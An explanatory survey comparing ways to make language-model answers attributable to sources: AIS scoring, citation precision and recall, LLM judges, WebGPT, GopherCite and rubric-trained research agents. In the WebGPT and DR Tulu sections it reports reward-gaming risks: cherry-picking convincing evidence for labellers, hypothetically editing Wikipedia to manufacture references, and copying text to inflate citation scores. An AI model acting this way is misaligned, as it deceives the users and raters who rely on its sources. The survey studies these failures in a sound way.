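# Making language-model answers attributable to sources: WebGPT, LaMDA, RARR and attribute-first generation compared

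## What an attributable answer is and how attribution is scored

An answer from a language model is attributable when a reader can check each of its claims against a named source. *Attribution* is the relation between a claim and an identified source that supports it. A *citation* is the visible pointer from part of the answer to that source, which can be a number, a link or a highlighted passage. Commercial search products such as Bing Chat and Perplexity were giving cited answers by 2023, and deep research agents now run many searches to produce long reports with many links. Researchers have developed quite different ways to make answers attributable, including OpenAI's WebGPT, Google's LaMDA and RARR, and the later method of attribute-first generation. Comparing them requires a measure of how well an answer is attributed, but people disagree about which measure to use, as well as about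 the methods themselves.

A language model's answers are hard to attribute because of how it is trained. It learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time, and what it learns is spread over billions of numerical weights. The output doesn't record which document, if any, a statement came from, and a false date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

The obvious remedy is *retrieval*, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the passages will support the answer. *RARR* (Gao, Dai et al., 2022) cites earlier findings that models given retrieved documents add information that the documents lack, ignore the documents, or contradict them. Ignoring them can even make an answer more accurate, because searches return bad passages too. A developer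 who optimises only for correct answers may therefore build a system that attributes poorly.

Developers commonly improve a model's behaviour in one of two ways. They can *prompt it with examples*, putting a few worked cases in the input so that the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. Or they can *fine-tune* it, changing its weights by training it further on examples of the task. Prompting needs very little data (six demonstrations were enough to make one part of RARR work), while fine-tuning usually needs thousands of examples.

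### True, supported, derived

Suppose a model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and cites a page about the tonnage of its steel that gives no dates. The claim is true, but the page does not support it and is not where the model got it. Now suppose the model writes 1923, an error from its training data, and a search finds a page with the same wrong year. The page supports the claim, but the claim is false and did not come from the page. Finally, suppose the model reads a page that gives 1923 as the year construction began, and reports it as the year the bridge opened. The claim comes from the page, but it is false and the page does not support it.

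Nearly all the scores in use measure whether a source supports a claim. They don't measure whether the claim is true, which depends on the quality of the source, and this is a real gap. Gao, Dai and colleagues give the example of a passage about American peaches. One search found an article naming California as the top producer, and a differently worded search found a newer article saying South Carolina had overtaken it. Both claims can be attributed to a source. Finding out whether the model derived a claim from its source takes experiments on the model, because comparing the answer with the source doesn't show how the model produced it.

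### The AIS test

The usual human test of support is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Informally, a sentence *s* is attributable to source passages *P* if a reader would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*." In the formal version, a "generic hearer" must affirm that statement with a chosen level of confidence. The hearer must also read *s* as of a stated time, because the truth of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date.

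Most of the remaining definition deals with sentences that mean little out of context. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a system may reply "he was 25 years old". No source can support that string as it stands. The rater instead judges what linguists call its explicature, a paraphrase with the same truth conditions that stands on its own: George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A sentence in context then passes AIS under four conditions:

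1. The system supplies source passages along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone declarative proposition, which rules out questions.
4. The "according to" statement holds for that explicature.

Some inference is allowed. The passage that supports the Harrison claim contains only his date of birth and the album's release date, so the reader has to subtract one from the other.

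Annotators rate each output in two stages. They first see the output without the source and say whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because readers who have it tend to fill in what the output left vague. If the output passes, the annotators see the source and say whether it supports all the information in the output. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail counts as failure, and one bad phrase fails the whole output. Five people judged each item, and the majority decided.

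Agreement among these annotators was decent. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Agreement with two of the paper's authors, who served as experts on 50 examples from each of two datasets, was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61, and the annotators were generally more lenient than the experts. The work is also slow, with even practised annotators needing about 73 seconds for a conversational answer and over four minutes for a news summary.

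On one question-answering dataset, models that wrote without seeing the document had AIS scores of 22% to 25%, while the same kind of model with the document in its input scored about 87%. Surprisingly, text written by people often failed too. Journalists' highlights of their own articles passed AIS only 54.1% of the time, and the human replies in a dialogue dataset built on Wikipedia only 15.6%, because people add things they know. A model trained to imitate such text will learn to do the same, so attribution has to be an explicit aim in building a system.

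All-or-nothing marking works poorly for short outputs and worse for long ones, since one unattributable sentence in ten gives a score of zero. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators mark each sentence as attributable or not and averaged the results, so an answer with three attributable sentences out of four scores 0.75. The annotators judged each sentence against at most five *evidence snippets*, short passages that the system offers as support.

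### Replacing the rater with an entailment model

Human rating is expensive, so most published attribution scores are estimated automatically, usually with an *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise logically supports the hypothesis. Papers in this area repeatedly use TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a collection of entailment datasets.

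*Auto-AIS* is the estimate of AIS that comes out of such a model. In the 2022 version, for an answer *y* and a set of evidence snippets *A*:

auto-AIS(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of [ maximum over snippets *e* in *A* of NLI(*e*, *s*) ]

The program first rewrites each sentence so that it can stand alone, and this rewritten sentence serves as the automatic counterpart of the explicature. It then pairs each sentence with every snippet, keeps the highest entailment probability for each sentence, and averages these maxima. For example, if an answer has two sentences and two snippets, and the first sentence gets 0.95 and 0.10 while the second gets 0.30 and 0.40, the score is (0.95 + 0.40) / 2, or about 0.68.

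Because the formula takes the maximum over snippets, a sentence that needs one fact from each of two snippets scores low, since neither fully supports it, even though a human reader would pass it. In the published comparison, however, auto-AIS mostly scored too high. Before any revision, answers to factual questions by Google's PaLM model scored 45.6 on auto-AIS and 35.4 on human AIS, and auto-AIS was higher in all but one of the paper's paired results. The difference between two auto-AIS scores from the same set-up is more trustworthy than the level of either score.

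### Citation recall and citation precision

AIS in this form measures whether the evidence as a whole supports the answer, not whether each citation supports the statement it is attached to. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which includes the two measures that most later work uses.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences in an answer whose cited passages fully support them. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the entailment model classifies it as entailed by its cited passages joined into one text, and 0 otherwise. Joining the passages allows a sentence to score 1 when it needs two sources to support it.

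*Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not support the sentence but the remaining citations do.

A constructed answer of four sentences and three passages, A, B and C, shows how the counting goes.

| Sentence | Cites | What the passages do | Recall | Precision of each citation |
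|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A supports the sentence | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2 | A, B | A alone suffices; B alone does not | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| 3 | A, C | A and C together fall short | 0 | A: 0, C: 0 |
| 4 | none | | 0 | |

Recall is 2/4 and precision is 2/5. Sentence 4 lowers recall but not precision, because it has no citations. If B had also supported sentence 2 by itself, B would have scored 1 and precision would have been 3/5. The definition allows redundant sources because writers often cite two authorities for an important claim and readers may welcome it. Sentence 3 lowers both scores. Even if C supports half of it, C scores 0 because the entailment model outputs only yes or no.

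Other scorers give partial credit. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a track in 2024 for systems that retrieve documents and then write a cited answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, the organisers Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave a citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, they judged only the first passage each sentence cites. If A alone partially supports sentence 3 of the constructed answer, weighted precision is 2.5/3, or 0.83, compared with 0.40 under the earlier definition. Weighted recall is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

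*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2026) surveys 134 papers on text generation from evidence and examines 300 evaluation metrics. With so many metrics, a score such as "80% citation precision" means little unless the reader knows how precision was defined.

### What the scores reward, and what they miss

A system can do well on every score described so far by copying its sources, so a high score may mean only that the system says little of its own. A program that replaces the answer with a retrieved document reaches 100% attribution, since any document supports itself. Gao, Dai and colleagues noted this problem with their own measure and therefore paired it with a preservation score, which falls as a revision departs from the original text. The effect is milder in the AIS results for news summaries, where a system that only extracts sentences from the article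 scored 99.4% and one that writes its own scored 87.2%.

Gao, Yen and colleagues tested two such shortcuts on their benchmark. One returned the top search result as the answer and cited it, and the other returned only that result's first two sentences. Both earned nearly perfect citation scores. They did poorly only on the benchmark's other measures, because the first answer was unnaturally long and the second covered too little of the question. An evaluation therefore needs to measure usefulness as well as citation quality.

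Optimising answers for an automatic attribution score also inflates that score. In the same study, the researchers drew four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In the sample that people also rated, automatic recall on ambiguous factual questions rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while human-judged recall rose about half as much, from 74.7 to 79.3. On a second dataset, of "explain it simply" questions, automatic recall rose 10.2 points and human-judged recall rose 8.9. A model trained on an automatic attribution score is likely to show a similar gap.

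Scoring also errs in the other direction, because a scorer that requires support for every sentence marks down "I agree", which needs no source. Implied claims go unscored: "John ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left some, and nobody has settled whether a source must support that too. The scope of a claim also matters. "*Frozen* is a scary movie" is a general claim, while "I got scared watching *Frozen*" reports the speaker's own experience, for which the speaker is arguably the source.

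Gao, Yen and colleagues thought almost everything in a typical answer could be cited, so they scored every sentence. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators sort the statements in 1,200 model answers by where their content came from. Retrieved passages accounted for 87.0%. Another 9.3% followed from earlier statements in the answer itself (a sum, a deduction, an admission that the documents hold no answer), 3.1% came from the model's general knowledge, and 0.6% restated the user's question. Roughly one statement in eight therefore had nothing to cite, and a recall score that counts these statements is too low by about that much.

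Their larger objection is that entailment is the wrong measure of a citation's quality. A film script can support a statement about inertia as fully as a physics textbook can, and an entailment model scores the two alike. The model is given only the cited passages, so its score can't reflect whether the search results included a better source. Xu and colleagues had annotators mark which citations they would delete or add, explain why, and then rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5. Recall in the auto-AIS style correlated with these ratings at 0.409 per statement and 0.223 per answer, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Their own scorer, which prompts GPT-4o to follow steps similar to the annotators', reached 0.731 and 0.668.

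Some of that gap comes from how a good citation was defined. The raters followed guidelines that take credibility and redundancy into account, which gives a scorer built to the same guidelines an advantage over one meant only to detect support. The objection still holds for anyone who cares about good citations in the ordinary sense, because people evidently want more from a citation than entailment.

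### How well automatic judges agree with people

Many evaluators have moved from entailment models to general language models, known in this role as LLM judges. They give the judge a claim and a source and ask whether the source supports the claim. The judge's verdicts are useful only to the extent that they agree with those of careful people, and the evidence on that agreement is mixed and rather hard to interpret.

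Studies usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Like alpha, it is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement. Gao, Yen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.698 between their entailment-based recall and human workers' judgments, and 0.525 for precision. The corresponding accuracies were 85.1% and 77.6%. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the workers gave credit for partial support. In the same year, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported around 85% accuracy for GPT-4 as an evaluator of answers from Microsoft's New Bing, with the caution that GPT-4 also powered New Bing and so was evaluating its own output.

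*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven datasets into one test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. On claims from questions written by domain experts, most models scored near 60%. GPT-4 without fine-tuning did no better overall than the much smaller TRUE, and when prompted for a verdict alone, it was strongly biased towards accepting claims that people had judged unsupported. These models are long superseded, but the error analysis is still useful. Of over 300 mistakes by GPT-3.5, more than 66% came from missing a fine detail, such as a number or an event, or from failing to draw an inference that people draw easily. Another 26.8% arose because annotators had seen the whole web page and the model only an extract. Even a better judge would need the same text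 as the annotators to avoid this second kind of error.

The largest direct comparison is the TREC assessments, in which human assessors and GPT-4o each judged sentences from 45 system submissions as having full, partial or no support. On 6,742 pairs that the assessors judged from scratch, the two gave the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each used each label, chance would produce about 34% agreement, so the kappa is roughly 0.33, far below the figures from 2023. The assessors were much stricter, finding no support in 35% of the pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. When other assessors saw GPT-4o's label first and could correct it, agreement on a different set of topics was higher, at 72%. This increase is weak evidence of closer agreement, because seeing a label first biases assessors towards it.

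Thakur and colleagues asked an independent human judge to label 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the human assessors had disagreed, without showing the judge either verdict. On the from-scratch topics, the judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%; on the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. The assessors had often overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have accepted a claim based on their own knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o's mistakes included confusing police with security specialists, overlooking the ends of sentences, and giving "partial support" to passages that only shared a theme with the claim. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o considerably more than with the people, which may only show that language models make similar mistakes. One extra judge cannot settle who was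 right, but the results make it hard to treat the assessors' labels as the truth.

Human and GPT-4o judgments agreed more closely when Thakur and colleagues ranked whole systems by average score. The two rankings correlated above 0.79 on Kendall's tau, another statistic that is 1 for identical orders. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so an automatic judge that is adequate for deciding which of two systems attributes better may still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence has support.

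Reports from 2026 give higher agreement on single claims:

- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), on clinical claims with verbatim quotations as evidence, found a kappa of 0.858 and 0.810 between a DeepSeek judge and two annotators, who agreed with each other at 0.853. Every disagreement with the judge was a case where the judge was the stricter party.
- *Verified Misguidance* (2026) had GPT-4o mini classify citation failures along five dimensions and reports a kappa of 0.788 to 0.879 against the majority of three annotators, on 200 samples per dimension.
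- *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators and found raw agreement between 80.4% and 95.0%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one of the annotators accepted, apparently because it applied the criterion for overstatement more strictly.

Better models probably explain some of this, but the conditions were also easier. A judge is less likely to miss something in a short quotation than in a TREC passage of 500 to 1,000 characters. The first of these samples also had only 70 pairs. Two of the three studies used the verdicts of one of the judges being tested to select their samples, so supported and unsupported claims were more evenly balanced than they usually are in real answers. This balance affects how many of a judge's flags are wrong. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of claim, and 100 out of 1,000 claims lack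 support, it will flag 90 unsupported claims and 90 supported ones, so half of its flags will be wrong. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, only 10% would be wrong.

Taking a vote among several judges does not solve the problem, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), which measured how much judges disagree about citation support in the output of research agents. Each judge has its own threshold for calling a claim supported, and the average of several arbitrary thresholds is still arbitrary. The paper proposes calibrating the measure against a set of human-labelled cases and putting a bound on the remaining error. This is sound advice, though the TREC experience is a reason for caution about the labels. In practice, calibration is often less thorough. For example, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared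 the citations of 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified* and calibrated their judge of factual support by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

Success at judging support does not carry over to related tasks either. In the following year's TREC track, teams submitted automatic judgments of whether passages were relevant to a question. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best agreement with human assessors was only 0.30 to 0.34.

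### Where attribution can enter

A system can acquire its sources at different moments, and the main approaches differ chiefly in which one they choose.

- Before the writing: the system picks out exact source passages first and then writes each sentence from the passages assigned to it. This is attribute-first generation. WebGPT shares part of the idea, as it collects quotations while it browses and answers from them afterwards.
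- During the writing: the model produces the text and its citations in the same pass, usually with retrieved passages in its input. These are inline citations.
- After the writing: the system searches for sources for text that already exists, which is post-hoc attribution. It may leave the text alone or change it to fit what it finds. LaMDA's training teaches it to research and rewrite its own draft, while RARR does this from outside, for text from any model.

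## Training a model to browse and quote with human feedback

OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, when most language models answered questions from memory and gave no sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to search the web, collect quotations and answer from them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like why some words count as swear words. These questions need at least a paragraph and have no single correct answer, so the researchers had people compare answers and trained the model towards the preferred ones. They included the quotations mainly to help those people judge the answers.

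### A browser made of text

GPT-3 reads and writes only text, so the researchers built a text version of a browser. At each step, a program gives the model a summary of the current state, including the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of past actions. The model outputs one command, and the program carries it out and returns a new summary, which is the model's only memory of the earlier steps.

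| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Stores an extract, provided the text occurs on the current page |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves within the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and moves on to the writing |
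| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

Anything else the model writes has no effect but uses up one of its permitted actions.

The quote command matters most for attribution. The model writes out the passage it is quoting, or only the beginning and end, and the program searches for it on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If the program finds a match, it stores the extract with the page's title and domain name. It doesn't store invented quotations, because they don't match any text on the page.

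Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, runs out of actions (100 in the main evaluations) or reaches a limit on the total length of its extracts. If it has stored at least one extract, the program gives it the question and the numbered extracts, and it writes an answer with those numbers as citations, without further access to the pages. Unlike in attribute-first generation, nothing assigns a particular extract to a particular sentence, so the model can still add a fact from memory or cite the wrong number.

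The paper prints one randomly chosen answer, to the question about swear words. The model collected five extracts from three pages but cited only two extracts, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. The last sentence of the answer repeats its extract almost word for word. The sources are real and support the claims they are cited for, but citing a single page reflects little research for a question about history and culture.

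### What the labellers did

GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so the researchers first collected about 6,000 *demonstrations*, in which people answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 *comparisons*, in which a labeller saw two answers to the same question, with their extracts, and chose the better one or called a tie. About 92% of the demonstration questions and 98% of the comparison questions came from ELI5.

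A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,000 hours across the dataset. The researchers employed 56 contractors, but the five most active supplied around half the data. The "human preferences" in WebGPT are therefore largely those of a few educated freelancers working from one set of instructions. Two labellers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time.

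Labellers were instructed to rate how trustworthy each source was, mark how well each claim was supported, and compare the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The instructions listed unsupported information first among the things to weigh, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. For most of the project, however, labellers could give only the overall verdict in 90% of cases.

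Only that verdict went into the training, and the researchers treated "much better" the same as "better". Training on some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve their predictions of what labellers would prefer. The training therefore includes no check that each sentence is supported. An answer with one unsupported sentence can beat a duller answer that is fully supported, and the training signal doesn't indicate which sentence was unsupported.

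### From comparisons to a reward

Nakano and colleagues used the data in four ways.

1. *Imitation.* They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations, so that it learned to issue the commands a person had issued in the same situation.
2. *Reward model.* They trained a second model to read a question and an answer with its references and to output a single number, the reward, that predicts which answers people prefer.
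3. *Reinforcement learning.* The imitation model browsed and answered, the reward model scored the result, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the imitation model, because a model that optimises too hard finds answers that score well without being good.
4. *Best-of-n.* The system made 4, 16 or 64 complete attempts at a question and returned the one with the highest reward. This needs no further training, but it multiplies the cost of every answer.

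The reward model relies on a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

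WebGPT compares imitation alone with both ways of using the reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, and reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-n, so the main evaluations left reinforcement learning out.

Best-of-64 sampling did better than reinforcement learning, although it is simpler and both optimise the same reward. One reason is that 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model then chooses among the finished attempts. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n systems, so it was probably more likely to overrate the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces. Reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of a model's answers,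 which leaves less to choose from when the two methods are combined.

Best-of-n has a milder version of the same problem, because picking the highest-scoring of 64 attempts partly selects for the reward model's mistakes. The researchers therefore tracked progress with a separate reward model trained on different data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to 64 attempts, though the researchers expected it to become too optimistic well beyond that number.

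Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward by only about 0.13, which by the formula means people would prefer the new answers about 53% of the time.

### How good the answers were

Labellers preferred the answers of the best WebGPT system (175 billion parameters, best-of-64) to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time on unseen ELI5 questions, with ties counted as half. The system and the demonstrators used the same browser and supplied references, and the labellers followed the same procedure as in training. A model that only imitates people would not be expected to outperform them, so the result suggests that the human preference comparisons helped, although a model can also gain a little by imitating people without their occasional slips.

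In a second comparison, new contractors with only brief instructions preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reddit answers seldom have citations, so the researchers removed citations and references from WebGPT's answers to make the two harder to tell apart. The best earlier system, which used far less computation, was preferred to the same kind of answer 23% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% result from the first comparison, because people find it hard to judge accuracy without references, WebGPT's style was still recognisable, and many forum questions attract only a few careless replies.

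Neither number measures attribution. The 69% comes from readers who saw no citations, and the 56% is a preference between whole answers, so it doesn't show how many sentences in those answers the extracts support.

The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written so that some people will answer wrongly because of a misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure excludes replies such as "I have no comment", which counts as true and which GPT-3 gave to 49% of the questions under one of its prompts. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 at every model size but worse than people.

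### Judging by references, and what it rewards

Nakano and colleagues told labellers to judge whether the references supported each claim and not to worry about independent research. A careful reader can check a passage for support in a few minutes, while establishing whether a claim about tax law or immunology is true can take an expert an afternoon. Judging support also makes labellers more accurate and more consistent, because it is much easier to write clear instructions for checking support than for establishing truth. Labellers who agree more often produce less noisy data, so the reward model needs fewer comparisons. Users also benefit because they can follow the same references.

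The drawback is that the model chooses the evidence people use to judge it. Suppose a search turns up ten pages about a herbal remedy, eight reporting no effect and two reporting a cure. An answer that quotes only the two favourable pages is clear and confident, and every citation in it would pass the AIS test. An honest answer would report the conflicting findings, but it would be longer and less satisfying. The labeller sees only the extracts, so may well prefer the first answer. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, and they expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. Later evidence from deployed systems makes this concern harder to dismiss, because readers reward even citations that don't support the text.

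The WebGPT paper treats the model's tendency to accept a question's premises as an early sign of cherry-picking. To test this tendency, the researchers wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of about twenty conspiracy theories and misconceptions. For the moon landing, the neutral question asked when it happened and the affirming one asked why the government faked it. At all three model sizes, the affirming questions tended to draw inaccurate answers more often. With just 60 questions, the evidence is only suggestive, and it points partly the other way. The models rejected the false belief more often than they endorsed it, and larger models did so more. The wording of the question had no clear effect on how often they rejected or endorsed the belief.

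WebGPT also sometimes quoted unreliable sources. Asked in TruthfulQA whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited a web page in support. Few ELI5 questions are misleading in this way, so the model got little practice with them in training. The researchers suggested training on questions chosen to mislead it and paying closer attention to labellers' ratings of trustworthiness. They also worried that citations make false answers look authoritative, so WebGPT could make fewer errors than GPT-3 and still mislead people who trust it more.

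Nakano and colleagues propose to address cherry-picking with *debate*, which trains models to find evidence both for and against a claim and has a person judge after seeing both. In the herbal remedy example, the opposing model would gain by producing the eight pages that the first one left out. The labeller still wouldn't have to do any research, but the first model would no longer gain by leaving out contrary evidence. They did not try this. It would require an opposing model that is good at finding what is missing and labellers who can weigh two sets of extracts instead of one.

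In a more extreme case, the same incentive could lead a model to manufacture its own evidence. If WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If it had happened to try this, reinforcement learning would probably have made it do so more often. The researchers considered the risk very low for WebGPT because its browser could only send searches and follow existing links, but they thought developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving them web access.

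### GopherCite: one claim, one quotation

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), followed in March 2022. It is built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A program sends the user's question to Google unchanged and puts long stretches of the resulting pages into the model's input, up to 4,096 word fragments at a time, so the model does no browsing itself. The model then writes its claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it as one piece of text. While the model writes the quotation, the program allows only continuations that occur in the document, so the quotation is always verbatim.

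The order is the reverse of WebGPT's. With *c* standing for the retrieved documents:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The model generates its answer first and then selects a quotation to fit it. The documents are in its input throughout and may well have shaped the answer, but the researchers do not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim.

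Raters judged each response on two questions:

- *Plausible*: is the answer a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question?
- *Supported*: is the quotation sufficient to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

An answer does not count as supported if the rater knows it is false or if it needs extra information. As written, this standard is stricter than AIS.

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite without human demonstrations. They prompted Gopher with a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, and asked people which were good. They fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of the good answers to teach it the format. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer people preferred and whether an answer was both plausible and supported, giving the two predictions equal weight. GopherCite's reward therefore includes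 support directly, unlike WebGPT's, although the rating still covers the whole answer.

The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, for 115 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 questions from ELI5.

| System | Factual questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
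| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5 | |

With so few questions, each figure has a margin of six to eight points either way at 90% confidence, so the difference between 80.0 and 74.8 could be chance. The gain from choosing among many answers, about 30 points on the factual questions, is too large to be chance and agrees with the WebGPT result. The ELI5 questions were also easier than usual, because the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit answer included a link and was of moderate length.

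Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. The gap between this figure and WebGPT's 69% doesn't show that WebGPT was much better, because the GopherCite comparison used Reddit answers that gave sources, kept GopherCite's own evidence in, and had different raters and instructions.

GopherCite's most useful addition may be its ability to decline to answer. If the reward score of its best answer falls below a chosen threshold, it replies "I don't know". When Menick and colleagues set the threshold so that it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers were plausible and supported. The reward model's scores identified weak answers better than the probability the language model had assigned to its own text. A developer can adjust the threshold to suit the task, whereas WebGPT dodges a question only when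 it happens to imitate demonstrators who sometimes did so.

On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Gopher without sources scored 21.2%, so the quotations made almost no difference to truthfulness. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*.

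The raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't true, and the instructions arguably should have ruled them out. But Menick and colleagues found a deeper cause, which is that requiring a quote can push a model away from the truth. Probably no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a truthful answer has nothing to quote, while a false one can quote the slogan. WebGPT's 75% on the same dataset looks far better, perhaps partly because its labellers had to consider whether a source was trustworthy, while GopherCite passes on whatever Google returns. However, the two studies prepared and judged the answers differently, so the size of the gap shouldn't be taken literally.

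Some true claims also need more evidence than a single quotation can provide. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would have to list every president's occupations. It can cherry-pick here too, for example by citing a study that several others failed to replicate. Menick and colleagues also suggest debate as a remedy.

### Browsing agents and automatic rewards

Later developers kept the cycle of searching and reading but mostly replaced human comparisons with automatic grading, which makes much longer training practical. The best-known example is OpenAI's deep research. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI trained the agent by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. It works for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report that can cite specific sentences or passages.

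According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some training tasks had a known correct answer, others came with a *rubric* (a list of criteria for a good response), and a reasoning model graded the responses. If only the final answer counts, a report with the right answer and useless citations gets the full reward. A rubric could include criteria for citations, but OpenAI's account does not specify whether any did. At launch, the company acknowledged that the agent might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, a weakness much like WebGPT's. Since February 2026, users have been able to make part of that judgement themselves by restricting its searches to sites they trust.

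Open models trained with rewards that ignore citations can fail to cite their sources. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) observes that research on training search agents has typically relied only on outcome rewards, and proposes rubric rewards that take citations into account. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares its agent with earlier open ones trained largely on short questions with checkable answers. The earlier agents produced no citations, so their citation scores were zero.

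DR Tulu is an agent with 8 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and other institutions. The researchers first fine-tuned it on research sessions, generated largely by GPT-5, that included searches and cited answers. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 9,000 open-ended questions, each with its own rubric. A judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the rubric score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, an answer that fully meets a criterion of weight 2, half meets one of weight 1 and commits a fault of weight −1 scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3, or 0.5.

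The rubrics change during training. At each step, a language model reads several of the agent's answers to the same question, along with the search results from each attempt, and writes new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse. The program drops any new criterion on which all the answers score the same. New criteria can also penalise tricks as they appear. One of the paper's examples is copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

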